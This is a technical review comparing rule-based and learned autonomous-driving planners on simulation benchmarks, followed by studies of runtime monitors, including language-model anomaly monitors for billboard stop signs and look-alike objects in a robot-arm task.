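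DriveRL and PDM-Closed both receive exact positions, so neither has an advantage in perception, which is unusual in these comparisons. DriveRL's success suggests that the learned planners of 2023 lost largely because they trained only by imitation, whereas it practiced driving during training. Engineers still wrote many of the rules into DriveRL's reward.

NAVSIM tests planners on real camera recordings. *DriveMind* (2026) gives the score for its first version as

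PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A path that is perfect except for making 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 92 out of 100. A path with a zero for collisions or drivable area scores zero overall.

The Xiaomi team trained a camera-only planner, also called DriveZero, to copy DriveRL. It scores 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings and 89.1 for PDM-Closed. On the harder second version of NAVSIM, it scores 57.1 and PDM-Closed scores 56.6, a gap too small to mean much. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) list 51.3 on the same test for a planner given exact positions, so the reference figure varies between papers.

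However, NAVSIM scores a single four-second path against traffic that does not respond, so the result is weak evidence about compounding error. DriveZero also ranks its candidate paths with a network trained on scores from the same family as NAVSIM's, much as PDM-Closed benefited from imitating nuPlan's metric.

### PDM-Lite and learned drivers in CARLA

In the CARLA simulator, the policy drives the whole route. Bench2Drive, the most common CARLA test, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one difficult event. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the test's success rate as the share of routes finished in time with no traffic violation.

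The main rule-based driver here is PDM-Lite. It searches the lane map for a route, shifts the path around fixed obstacles, and brakes when it predicts a collision from exact positions and speeds. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with their learned driver, TFv6, which uses cameras, laser scans and radar. The table also includes two other learned drivers, one of which is the vision-language-action model SimLingo. The Longest6 routes are about 2 kilometres long, while the Town13 routes average 12.4 kilometres, with roughly 100 difficult events each, in a town that TFv6 had not trained on.

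| Driver | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 score | Town13 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (rules) | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 | 36.3 |
| TFv6 (learned) | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 | 3.5 |
| HiP-AD (learned) | 86.8 | 69.1% | 7 | not given |
| SimLingo (learned) | 85.1 | 67.2% | 22 | not given |

On short routes, TFv6 looks almost as good as PDM-Lite. On the longest routes, it completes 40% of the distance, against 83% for PDM-Lite, and commits many more infractions. Training on Town13 raised its score only to 5.3, so the unfamiliar town explains just part of the gap. Route length alone also matters a great deal. A driver that handled each event cleanly 99% of the time would get through 100 independent events in a row only 37% of the time.

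TFv6 also learned by imitating a rule-based teacher, a modified PDM-Lite, so the table partly measures how well a network copies rules. Nguyen and colleagues had restricted the teacher to road users within the student's camera view and made it brake earlier near hazards. It still scored 96.8 on Bench2Drive, with a success rate of 96.6%. The teacher therefore didn't need information about hidden cars to do well, although the extra caution may have made up for some of the loss, and it still had exact positions for everything in view.

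Nguyen and colleagues traced many failures of an earlier version to the route instructions, a series of points to drive towards. When the next point lay far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, path planning failed. When it lay in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it regardless of traffic. Both failures occurred in clear weather on open roads. Redesigning how the network receives these points reduced infractions overall but increased route deviations, because the car no longer quickly returned to the route after drifting off it.

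Some Bench2Drive results depend more on the test software than on the driver. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the benchmark's default controller can replace the model's steering with steering towards the next route point, and did so in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, a learned driver, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. The results of VAD, a similar model, barely changed. A dummy driver that ignored every sensor and followed the route at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6.

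Bench2Drive's comfort score has a related fault. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that, across eight models, the score had a 0.97 correlation with the time a car spent standing still. This is a serious problem for comparing failure types, because a car that gets stuck is rated as driving smoothly.

### The same route with one thing changed

Models often train on the same kinds of CARLA event that the benchmarks test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore tests them on 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair has a standard CARLA event, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The other has an unfamiliar version, such as an animal crossing instead, at the same place and in the same traffic. The success rates below come from these tests, except those for TFv6, which come from the public leaderboard as reported in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic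 Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

| Driver | Input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite, extended (rules) | Exact positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned) | Exact positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| TFv6 (learned) | Cameras, laser, radar | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| TransFuser++ (learned) | Camera, laser | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo (learned) | Camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
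| HiP-AD (learned) | Cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |

PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions, so detection errors cannot explain why it lost 27 points. On construction sites, it had apparently learned to react to the traffic cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0.

The rule-based row is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite specifically to handle the new events and use it to check that each route is solvable, whereas the learned drivers were not allowed to train on those events. A fair test of how rules generalise would need a version of PDM-Lite written before anyone had seen the new routes.

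The learned drivers' failures follow a pattern. Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four strongest (PlanT 2.0, TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD) and found the steepest losses where the right response was an unusual one:

- **Blocked road.** With trucks or hay bales across the whole road, the drivers often failed to stop. TransFuser++ in one case detected a vehicle and still planned to drive at full speed.
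- **Painted wall.** Most of these walls carried a photograph of a road. All four drivers went from nearly perfect scores to zero, including the one with a laser scanner.
- **People walking in the lane.** SimLingo collided on 87% of these routes, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there.
- **Unfamiliar obstacles.** Large objects in plain view went unavoided, and combined scores fell to between 11 and 23.

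Braking for something ahead carried over much better, with an average loss of about 7% in the combined score. Stop signs partly covered by stickers or snow affected only one of the four drivers, SimLingo. Its stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of routes, but only because it stopped too far from the line. The drivers also did well in tests of ignoring things that called for no reaction, such as printed pictures beside the road. The main exception was PlanT 2.0, which swerved around a harmless mailbox.

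Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found that TFv6 hit fixed objects on 15.0% of Fail2Drive routes, pedestrians on 6.3% and vehicles on 4.7%. It drove too slowly on 72.3%.

### Learned state machines against neural networks

Engineers can also have a computer search for the rules. Several earlier papers compared policies found this way with neural networks and concluded that the rule-based policies perform better in unfamiliar conditions. Rajabpour and colleagues repeated those experiments and found that much of the difference came from how the experiments were set up.

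In a racing simulator, neural networks had lapped their training tracks faster than the programs but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete laps, and about 70% to 75% of those also completed each of two new tracks. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete laps, but all four completed both new tracks. They also lapped the training track faster than the program did (2:24 against 2:38), so slow driving does not fully explain why they generalised. Training was unreliable, though, since most networks never learned to complete their training track.

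In a grid world, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the cells around the agent, as the programs had received, plus the agent's last action. Networks in earlier tests had received the entire grid or used a complicated memory. After training on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells, the simple network fully solved four of five tasks on 100 by 100 grids, while the program-search method fully solved two.

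The test closest to driving used the state machine for leaving a parking space. An algorithm produced its rules by alternating between finding good sequences of moves and fitting a state machine to them. The policies were trained with wider gaps between the parked cars and then tested with tighter ones.

| Policy | Success, training gaps | Success, tighter gaps | Runs that solved all 100 tighter cases |
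|---|---|---|---|
| State machine (30 runs) | 26% | 16% | 2 |
| Neural network (15 runs) | 86% | 18% | 0 |

The state machines' performance dropped less than the networks' between the two settings, but it was much lower to begin with. Two state machines solved every case in both settings, and no network did. Anyone who can train many policies and keep the best might prefer state machines for that reason, but neither method was reliable.

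Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would require skills that networks are bad at learning, such as keeping a queue of places still to visit. On a maze of this kind, a language model wrote a search program that solved every case, while the networks mostly failed on even the small version. The comparison is uneven because the program can jump between distant cells, while the network has to move step by step.

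### What the simulators leave out

None of the tests above runs a rule-based planner on camera input. PDM-Closed and PDM-Lite get exact positions from the simulator, so detector errors cannot occur. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that real cars may lack the maps and precise perception PDM-Closed needs. PDM-Closed could score much lower with an ordinary detector, but none of these tests measures the difference.

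Simulators also cause some failures. Hallgarten and colleagues found that PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 of the 1,118 nuPlan scenes. In 20 of the 51, the simulation had started the car in an impossible position or made an object appear right in front of it. In another eight, the simulated traffic behaved absurdly, for example by running a red light. Most of the remaining 23 were ordinary errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line, and none was an interactive lane change.

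The simulated traffic is another weakness, because replayed cars ignore the car under test and Dauner and colleagues describe the ones that react as unrealistically passive. The Xiaomi team trained DriveRL against more lifelike traffic to prepare it for real roads, but this improved its nuPlan results only a little. The team attributes the small gain to nuPlan's simple traffic.

TFv6 fails on 13% of Bench2Drive routes, but each route contains a difficult event by design. Nobody knows how often such events occur per mile of ordinary driving, so these results can't be used to predict what share of a monitor's alarms on the road would be real.

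## Monitoring experiments on rule-based driving software

Rule-based driving software usually sends its controller a list of future positions and speeds. A monitor can check that list against written requirements and correct it before the car follows it. In simulation, this works well for those requirements as long as perception is correct. It does not help when the car sees a stop sign pictured on a billboard, and researchers have turned to language models for that problem.

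### Correcting a plan before it breaks the law

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) added a monitor of this kind to versions 6.0 and 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The monitor edits the messages that Apollo's perception, planning and control modules send each other, so it needs no access to the modules' inner workings. Its requirements are Chinese traffic laws that an earlier project wrote in signal temporal logic. For example, if the light is red and the car is within two metres of the stop line and not turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within three seconds.

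For each plan, REDriver calculates robustness, a measure of how far the plan is from breaking a rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan never exceeds 85, the robustness is 5. For a rule that must always hold, REDriver uses the lowest value at any moment in the plan. When two conditions must both hold, it uses the lower of their values, and when either is enough, it uses the higher. A value of zero or less means a violation. REDriver repairs any plan whose robustness falls to a chosen threshold θ, because predictions about other road users may be wrong and reacting late is risky.

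Sun and colleagues work through a car that approaches a junction at about 7 metres per second while the light changes.

| Time | Distance to stop line | Predicted light | Robustness of the plan so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44 m | Green | 42 |
| 2 s | 30.7 m | Yellow | 28.7 |
| 4 s | 19.2 m | Yellow | 17.2 |
| 6 s | 8.15 m | Yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 0.75 m past the line | Red | 0 |

Until the last row, the robustness is the distance to the line minus the two metres in the rule. With the threshold θ set to 10 for this example, the plan's robustness first falls below it at six seconds. REDriver then calculates the gradient for each variable at that moment, which is how much the robustness would change if that variable changed slightly. Speed has almost no effect. The distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5.

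The plan's robustness is 3.85 below the threshold, and 3.85 / 0.5 = 7.7, so REDriver moves the planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres. Because the stop line and the junction are in the same place, both distances increase and the robustness rises to 13.85, which is more than the threshold requires. The repair leaves the last point of the plan unchanged, past the line. REDriver does not model how one planned point constrains the next and depends on Apollo to keep replanning as the car moves.

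The tests used situations that reliably make Apollo break traffic laws, with 100 simulated runs for each setting. The table shows how many runs at three junctions obeyed the traffic-light law.

| Junction | Apollo 7.0 alone | θ = 0 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 42 | 43 |

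At the first two junctions, Apollo was too cautious. It sometimes stopped at a green light when it had enough room to pass, which also breaks the law. REDriver made it proceed, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45. At the T-junction, heavy traffic made Apollo issue stop commands, which override the planned path, so REDriver's repairs often had no effect.

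The collapse at θ = 1.0 happens because many lawful plans have a robustness of exactly 1, so REDriver starts repairing plans that don't need it. At the T-junction, the share of plans it changed rose from 8% to 52%. The best threshold also differed between junctions, and the headline improvements use whichever threshold did best, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

Sun and colleagues tested 14 laws and sub-clauses. With REDriver, Apollo obeyed seven of them in more than half of the runs. They attribute the poorer results on the other seven to the simulator, which ignores some commands, such as those for fog lights. The check took under 2.5 milliseconds on average and under 12 at worst, and the average repair moved the planned position by less than a metre.

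*SENTIL* (2026) describes a temporal-logic monitor that ran live on Apollo during a 15-minute, 8.2-kilometre drive in CARLA. Its memory use depends on the time limits in the formula, not on the length of the drive. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a method that checks logs from Autoware, another open-source driving system, against a formally verified model of its controller, but only after the drive. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a monitor for adaptive cruise control that also changes the car's behaviour, rewriting the controller's output so that the safety requirement holds throughout. The monitor is a state machine with five control modes and an extra state for safety failure.

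### Safe driving that fails the mission

A car can keep its distance from everything and still go to the wrong place. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a rule-based planner in a highway simulator a mission with required checkpoints, restricted areas and limited fuel. They then corrupted the planner's high-level commands, so that it might skip a checkpoint or cut through a restricted area. They tested each monitor on 108 of these faulty runs.

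| Monitor | Faults detected | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Collision-avoidance method (ORCA) | 0% | 40% | 49.6 |
| Switch to a backup when driving becomes unsafe | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, checked at the current moment | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Safety and mission rules, predicted several steps ahead | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The zeros are almost guaranteed by design, because those monitors had no information about checkpoints, restricted areas or fuel. The monitor in the fourth row detected 41% of the faults but saved no missions, because by the time a rule was broken, the mission often could no longer be saved. The last monitor simulates each command before the car carries it out, and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish the mission.

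How far ahead the monitor predicts matters more than how many faults it flags. With one-step prediction, it flagged 97% of upcoming faults, but the car completed only 52% of its missions. With four steps, it flagged 86% and the car completed 72%. On fault-free runs, the monitor rejected 1% to 11% of good commands, depending on the number of steps.

The fallback activated in all 30 missions that still failed, but it only slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Of these 30 runs, 24 included a physical safety failure. Better detection would have helped in at most nine, where the alarm came late or never.

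Tsai and Hariri also ran a small trial, with 36 runs per method, in which a neural network supplied the commands. The network completed 28% of its missions without a monitor, 25% with a monitor for physical safety and 75% with the mission monitor. The rule-based planner also completed 75% with the mission monitor. This monitor reads only the commands, so it can work with either kind of planner.

### The billboard in the simulator

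All of these monitors take perception as given, and Sun and colleagues say outright that they assume accurate sensor data. The experiments by Elhafsi and colleagues start from the opposite case, in which the perception output is arguably correct and still misleading. They drove a car with a state machine planner and one forward-facing camera through 69 hand-made situations in CARLA, spread over all of the simulator's public maps:

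- **Ordinary stop signs:** 10 cases.
- **Ordinary traffic lights:** 10 cases.
- **Stop signs pictured on a billboard or poster:** 16 cases.
- **Trucks carrying a traffic light:** 18 cases.
- **Strange objects in the next lane:** 15 cases, each with an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train.

The planner gets the real signs and lights from the simulator, and the YOLOv8 detector adds any others that it finds in the camera image. A billboard stop sign passes through the planner like this:

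1. The billboard comes into view. The simulator does not list it as a sign, but YOLOv8 finds a red octagon with the right lettering and reports a stop sign.
2. A real sign comes with a marked stopping area. The billboard has none, so the planner chooses the point on its route nearest to the detection, which is in the traffic lane beside the billboard.
3. The planner stops the car at that point, as its rule for stop signs requires.
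4. After a temporary stop, the car drives on.

On a freeway, this leaves the car stationary in moving traffic. A traffic light on a truck causes a similar problem. The planner counts the red, yellow and green pixels in the detected patch and takes the most common colour as the signal, so it can assign a colour to a light that is switched off.

Elhafsi and colleagues report that every edge case made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction. Because the planner's rules cover only signs and lights, these stops are easy to explain for the billboards and trucks but harder to explain for the strange objects.

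### A language model as the monitor

Another detector, OWL-ViT, turned the camera image into a short text list twice a second. OWL-ViT can look for anything described in words, so the researchers gave it a vocabulary of objects combined with phrases such as "near the road". The list then went to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a text-only language model.

The prompt told the model to act as the car's fault monitor and answer four questions about each object. Is it common to see while driving? Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour? Can the vehicle drive safely near it? Could it cause unsafe or unpredictable manoeuvres? The model then labelled each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or an anomaly. The prompt included a worked example in which a pedestrian with a bright green balloon is flagged because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light.

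The table shows the results with OWL-ViT's descriptions and the results of a second run, in which the language model received correct descriptions from the simulator.

| Situation | Caught, OWL-ViT | False positives, OWL-ViT | Caught, true descriptions | False positives, true descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop signs | | 9% | | 3% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | | 46% | | 15% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 14% | 100% | 4% |
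| Traffic light on a truck | 84% | 20% | 100% | 6% |
| Strange object | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| All (50 anomalies, 1,585 normal observations) | 92% | 22% | 100% | 8% |

Ordinary traffic lights caused nearly two thirds of the false alarms in the first run. Correct descriptions removed most of the errors, so OWL-ViT was the weaker of the monitor's two parts. It sometimes described a real stop sign as an "image of a stop sign on a billboard", perhaps because the simulated lighting made the background look flat.

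The language model made mistakes of its own. In one scene it had a correct description of a billboard with a stop sign but classified it as normal because a car should recognise and obey stop signs. In another it flagged "a building by the road", which it had classified as normal many times before. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed both answers. Its explanations often closely followed the example in the prompt.

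In Elhafsi and colleagues' experiment, the monitor raised alarms but was not connected to the brakes or any other fallback, so the results do not show whether the car would have driven more safely with it.

### Uneven scoring

The study calculated its detection and false positive rates differently. It counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor raised at least one alarm while the anomaly was in view, but it scored each check during normal driving separately. At two checks a second, a 22% false positive rate means about 26 false alarms a minute (0.22 × 120). Even the 8% rate with true descriptions means almost ten a minute.

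Scoring by interval also makes it easier to catch anomalies by luck. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of its checks would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.78¹⁰) of at least one alarm in ten checks, or five seconds, which matches the language model's result. This calculation overstates the effect of luck if the anomalies were in view for less than five seconds or if real alarms come in clusters, which is likely because neighbouring frames look alike. The run with true descriptions is stronger evidence, because the monitor caught all 50 anomalies, while random alarms on 8% of checks would catch about 57% in ten checks.

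### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain outputs

Elhafsi and colleagues compared the language model with two standard methods that don't use language. Both methods monitored DETR, an object detector trained on the same data as YOLOv8.

SCOD measures how uncertain a network's output is. Training data determine some aspects of a network's weights much better than others, and SCOD gives an image a high score if the output for it depends heavily on the poorly determined ones.

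The other method measures how unusual the image is. It takes the features x that the network computes from an image and compares them with ordinary driving, using the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average of the features and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. Elhafsi and colleagues fitted a mixture of several such clusters to images from the ordinary drives.

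The researchers ran two tests. In the first, the methods had to catch the semantic anomalies, with thresholds set to give 5% false positives on ordinary driving. In the second, the methods had to catch the detector's mistakes during ordinary driving, such as a misclassified object, and the researchers loosened the thresholds until about half of the normal cases triggered an alarm.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False positives | Perception errors caught | False positives |
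|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

In the first test, the language model is most fairly compared with the Mahalanobis distance, because their false positive rates are almost equal. The language model caught nearly twice as many anomalies. SCOD had a much lower false positive rate, so part of its lower detection rate comes from a stricter threshold. It caught 63% of the trucks carrying traffic lights but only 13% of the billboards. The car's perception system often missed the simulated truck altogether, which gave SCOD a real perception error to detect.

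In the second test, a monitor that raised alarms at random would have equal rates in the last two columns, and only SCOD does better than that. The language model raised alarms on correct detections far more often than on wrong ones, which makes sense because it read OWL-ViT's list and had no information about DETR's confidence. A car with both monitors would cover more kinds of failure but would also have the false alarms of both.

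### A faster monitor on the same scenes

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) queried language models over a network from a small onboard computer. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the average response time was 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels about 47 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 283 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

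Their monitor therefore has a fast stage and a slow stage. The fast stage turns the description of a scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It compares this embedding with those of previous ordinary scenes and raises an alarm if none is close enough. Only after an alarm does the slow stage run, using a larger language model to decide whether the unusual thing is dangerous and which fallback to use. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast stage, and the slow stage correctly let the drone land as planned.

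While the slow stage runs, the controller makes only movements that keep every fallback possible, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the landing place that the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the delay reached it 23% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues tested the fast stage on the CARLA scenes from 2023. They computed the embeddings with the language models MPNet and Mistral, and with CLIP, which embeds images directly.

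| Monitor | What it received | Anomalies caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GPT-3 (the 2023 method) | OWL-ViT descriptions | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4, one-word answer | OWL-ViT descriptions | 74% | 19% |
| MPNet embeddings | True descriptions | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings | True descriptions | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning | Camera image | 89% | 10% |
| CLIP embeddings | Camera image | 86% | 5% |
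| CLIP embeddings, new routes | Camera image | 99% | 57% |

The second column accounts for much of the difference in the third and fourth. Mistral's embeddings were given true descriptions, which contributes to their large apparent advantage over the 2023 method. When the 2023 monitor had true descriptions, it caught every anomaly with 8% false positives. The clear gain is in speed, since a Mistral embedding takes about a third of a second to compute and an MPNet embedding about 0.03 seconds.

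In the last row, the store of ordinary scenes came only from routes without anomalies, so the test streets were new. CLIP raised an alarm on 57% of normal scenes because its embeddings capture a place's appearance as well as its meaning. A car that regularly drives on unfamiliar roads would have the same problem. All the anomalies in these CARLA scenes required a fallback, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the slow stage distinguishes harmless anomalies from dangerous ones.

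### Real roads and newer models

Simulated billboards are fairly easy to recognise as anomalies. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 12 real situations that have confused automated cars and gave descriptions of them to four openly available language models. The models' stated confidence that a scene was anomalous varied widely:

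| Situation | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck with printed stop signs | 90% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| Truck carrying traffic lights | 85% | 60% | 18% | 85% |
| Car with a picture of cyclists on its rear | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |

Using a larger model did not help much, as the 70-billion-parameter model was less confident on the trucks than the 8-billion-parameter one. The test was also easier than real driving. OWL-ViT's prompts included a phrase for each of the 12 situations, such as "rear of a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs", so the detector could pass the answer to the language model. The test included no ordinary scenes, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored perfectly.

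Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, object to replacing images with text descriptions, because a list of objects omits most of what is in the picture. They tested 33 vision-language models, which accept images directly, on photographs of real roads. Their method first asks the model to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light, and then asks whether the scene as a whole is anomalous. This raised the share of anomalies caught by about 18.5 percentage points compared with asking only the second question.

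The method is slow because it needs five queries per image, so Brusnicki and colleagues used it to label about 10,000 images, with human corrections to some labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them to label an image in one step. That model detected 90.8% of the anomalies in a balanced test set and classified 93.8% of all images correctly, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. At two checks a second, that would be about four false alarms a minute. The "anomaly" label is also broad. It applied to 61% of the images in the larger human-checked set, so it covers many things that would not cause a driving error.

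Monitoring video has proved harder. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) optimised a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from NVIDIA, cutting the time it took to check a scene from 25 seconds to about half a second. On clips from British hazard-perception practice tests, it caught 51 of 66 hazards and raised false alarms on 84 of 180 normal stretches of video. A more heavily compressed version caught only 7 of the hazards but had the best overall accuracy, 69% against 60%, because it called almost everything normal and most of the video was normal.

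Runwal and colleagues aimed to catch at least 90% of hazards with at least 80% precision. They count the precision target as met, at 82.8%, but they measured that figure on still photographs of road damage. Damage appeared in 79% of those photographs, so a monitor that raised an alarm every time would have had 79% precision. On video, the precision was 38%.

### Judging the car's action

All of the language-model monitors above check only the scene, so a monitor that flags every billboard with a stop sign on it will also raise an alarm when the car correctly drives past. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, instead examines whether the car's action fits the scene.

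The monitor first uses a short video clip, ending before the car visibly reacts, to predict whether a good driver would continue, slow, stop or wait. It then compares that prediction with a description of the car's actual motion. In a case with a billboard over a freeway, the model predicted "continue" but the car braked to a standstill, and the mismatch set off the alarm. The comparison uses a fixed table, which the model applied correctly in 180 of the 181 cases where its prediction was right. The table treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so the monitor does not flag a car that slows for a billboard without stopping.

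Adejumo and colleagues tested this approach on 235 computer-generated clips. It caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% when the same model processed the whole video and produced a single verdict. False alarms rose from 7% to 12% of the normal clips. The researchers used the same clips to choose the prompt from more than 30 wordings, so results on new scenes could be worse.

A variant of the method, with the end of the first stretch marked by hand, caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless. It caught only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. A missed alarm is likely to do the most harm in these cases. The variant took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre graphics processor, so for now it can only review a drive afterwards, not intervene during it.

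## The same language-model monitor on a learned manipulation policy

In their driving experiments, Elhafsi and colleagues knew why the car failed, because its rules made it stop for anything the detector reported as a stop sign. They also tested the same kind of language-model monitor on a simulated robot arm whose learned policy has no written rules. The monitor again flagged most of the misleading objects, but its alarms barely predicted when the arm would fail.

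### How CLIPort puts blocks in bowls

The arm's policy, CLIPort, learned by imitation. It combines CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, with a second network for precise movement. Its input is a top-down colour and depth image of the table and a written instruction, such as "put the red blocks in a gray bowl". *CLIPort* (2021), the paper that introduced it, splits each move into two steps:

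1. The network scores every pixel as a place to pick something up, and the arm goes to the pixel with the highest score.
2. The network compares a small patch of the image around that pixel with the rest of the table, in 36 rotations, and the arm puts the object down at the best match.

The policy then receives a new image and repeats the process. CLIPort does not produce a list of blocks and bowls, so an engineer has nothing like "stop sign within 50 m" to inspect. It also cannot detect when the task is complete, so the arm keeps moving until something outside the policy ends the episode.

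Elhafsi and colleagues used a single CLIPort policy trained on many tabletop tasks, including this one, putting blocks in bowls. Every episode had two blocks of one random colour and two bowls of another. In 250 episodes, the table held nothing else. In another 250, the researchers added a neutral object that looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, such as a honey dipper. In the last 250, they added a look-alike, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple. An episode succeeded only if both blocks ended up in bowls.

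### The prompt and the autoencoder

The prompt described the language model, again text-davinci-003, as the fault monitor for a robot arm whose vision might mistake a similar object for a block or a bowl. It included an instruction to flag anything with "any similarity with the blocks or bowls just in case". For each object, the model described the shape and colour, compared them with those of the blocks and bowls, and stated whether the robot could misidentify the object. It then gave one verdict for the whole scene. Unlike the driving prompt, this one had no worked example, because the model tended to copy examples too closely.

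The simulator supplied the object descriptions because pretrained detectors performed poorly on its images. As in the second driving run, the monitor's input therefore contained no perception errors.

For comparison, the researchers trained an autoencoder on images from CLIPort's training tasks. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction error on training scenes where CLIPort had succeeded.

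| Episodes (250 of each) | Policy failed | Language model raised an alarm | Autoencoder raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | About 30% | Not given | Not given |
| Neutral object | 46% | 16% | 24% |
| Look-alike | 54% | 86% | 51% |

A person would flag every look-alike and none of the neutral objects, so the language model came much closer to human judgment than the autoencoder did. Some of its mistakes came from working with text. For example, it did not flag a light brown fedora next to an orange bowl, because the colours look alike but have different names. Some of the false alarms on neutral objects may have occurred because the researchers reused look-alikes as neutral objects. A red cup was a look-alike for a red bowl but could serve as a neutral object when the bowls were another colour, even though it is still shaped roughly like a bowl.

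The autoencoder raised alarms in 20% of the successful episodes with a neutral object and 50% of those with a look-alike, although its threshold should give about 5% on familiar scenes. The extra object changed the conditions, and an autoencoder also reconstructs its own training images better than new ones.

### Alarms and failures

These alarm rates measure whether a monitor detects odd objects. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs, because good results at detecting unusual inputs can give a false impression of safety. Elhafsi and colleagues report how often the policy failed with and without an alarm, so their monitor can be judged this way.

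| Episodes | Monitor | Failed after an alarm | Failed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | Language model | 113 of 216 (52%) | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Look-alike | Autoencoder | 70 of 127 (55%) | 66 of 123 (54%) |
| Neutral object | Language model | 17 of 39 (44%) | 97 of 211 (46%) |
| Neutral object | Autoencoder | 33 of 60 (55%) | 81 of 190 (43%) |

A useful monitor would have a much higher percentage in the third column than in the fourth. With look-alikes, the language model shows the opposite pattern, and the policy failed more often when the monitor raised no alarm. But only 34 episodes had no alarm, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if alarms and failures were unrelated. The autoencoder's apparent success with neutral objects could also be due to chance.

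In Elhafsi and colleagues' tests, the language model raised alarms in 83% of the failures with look-alikes (113 of 136). But it also raised alarms in 90% of the successful episodes (103 of 114), which the researchers acknowledge is a high number of false positives.

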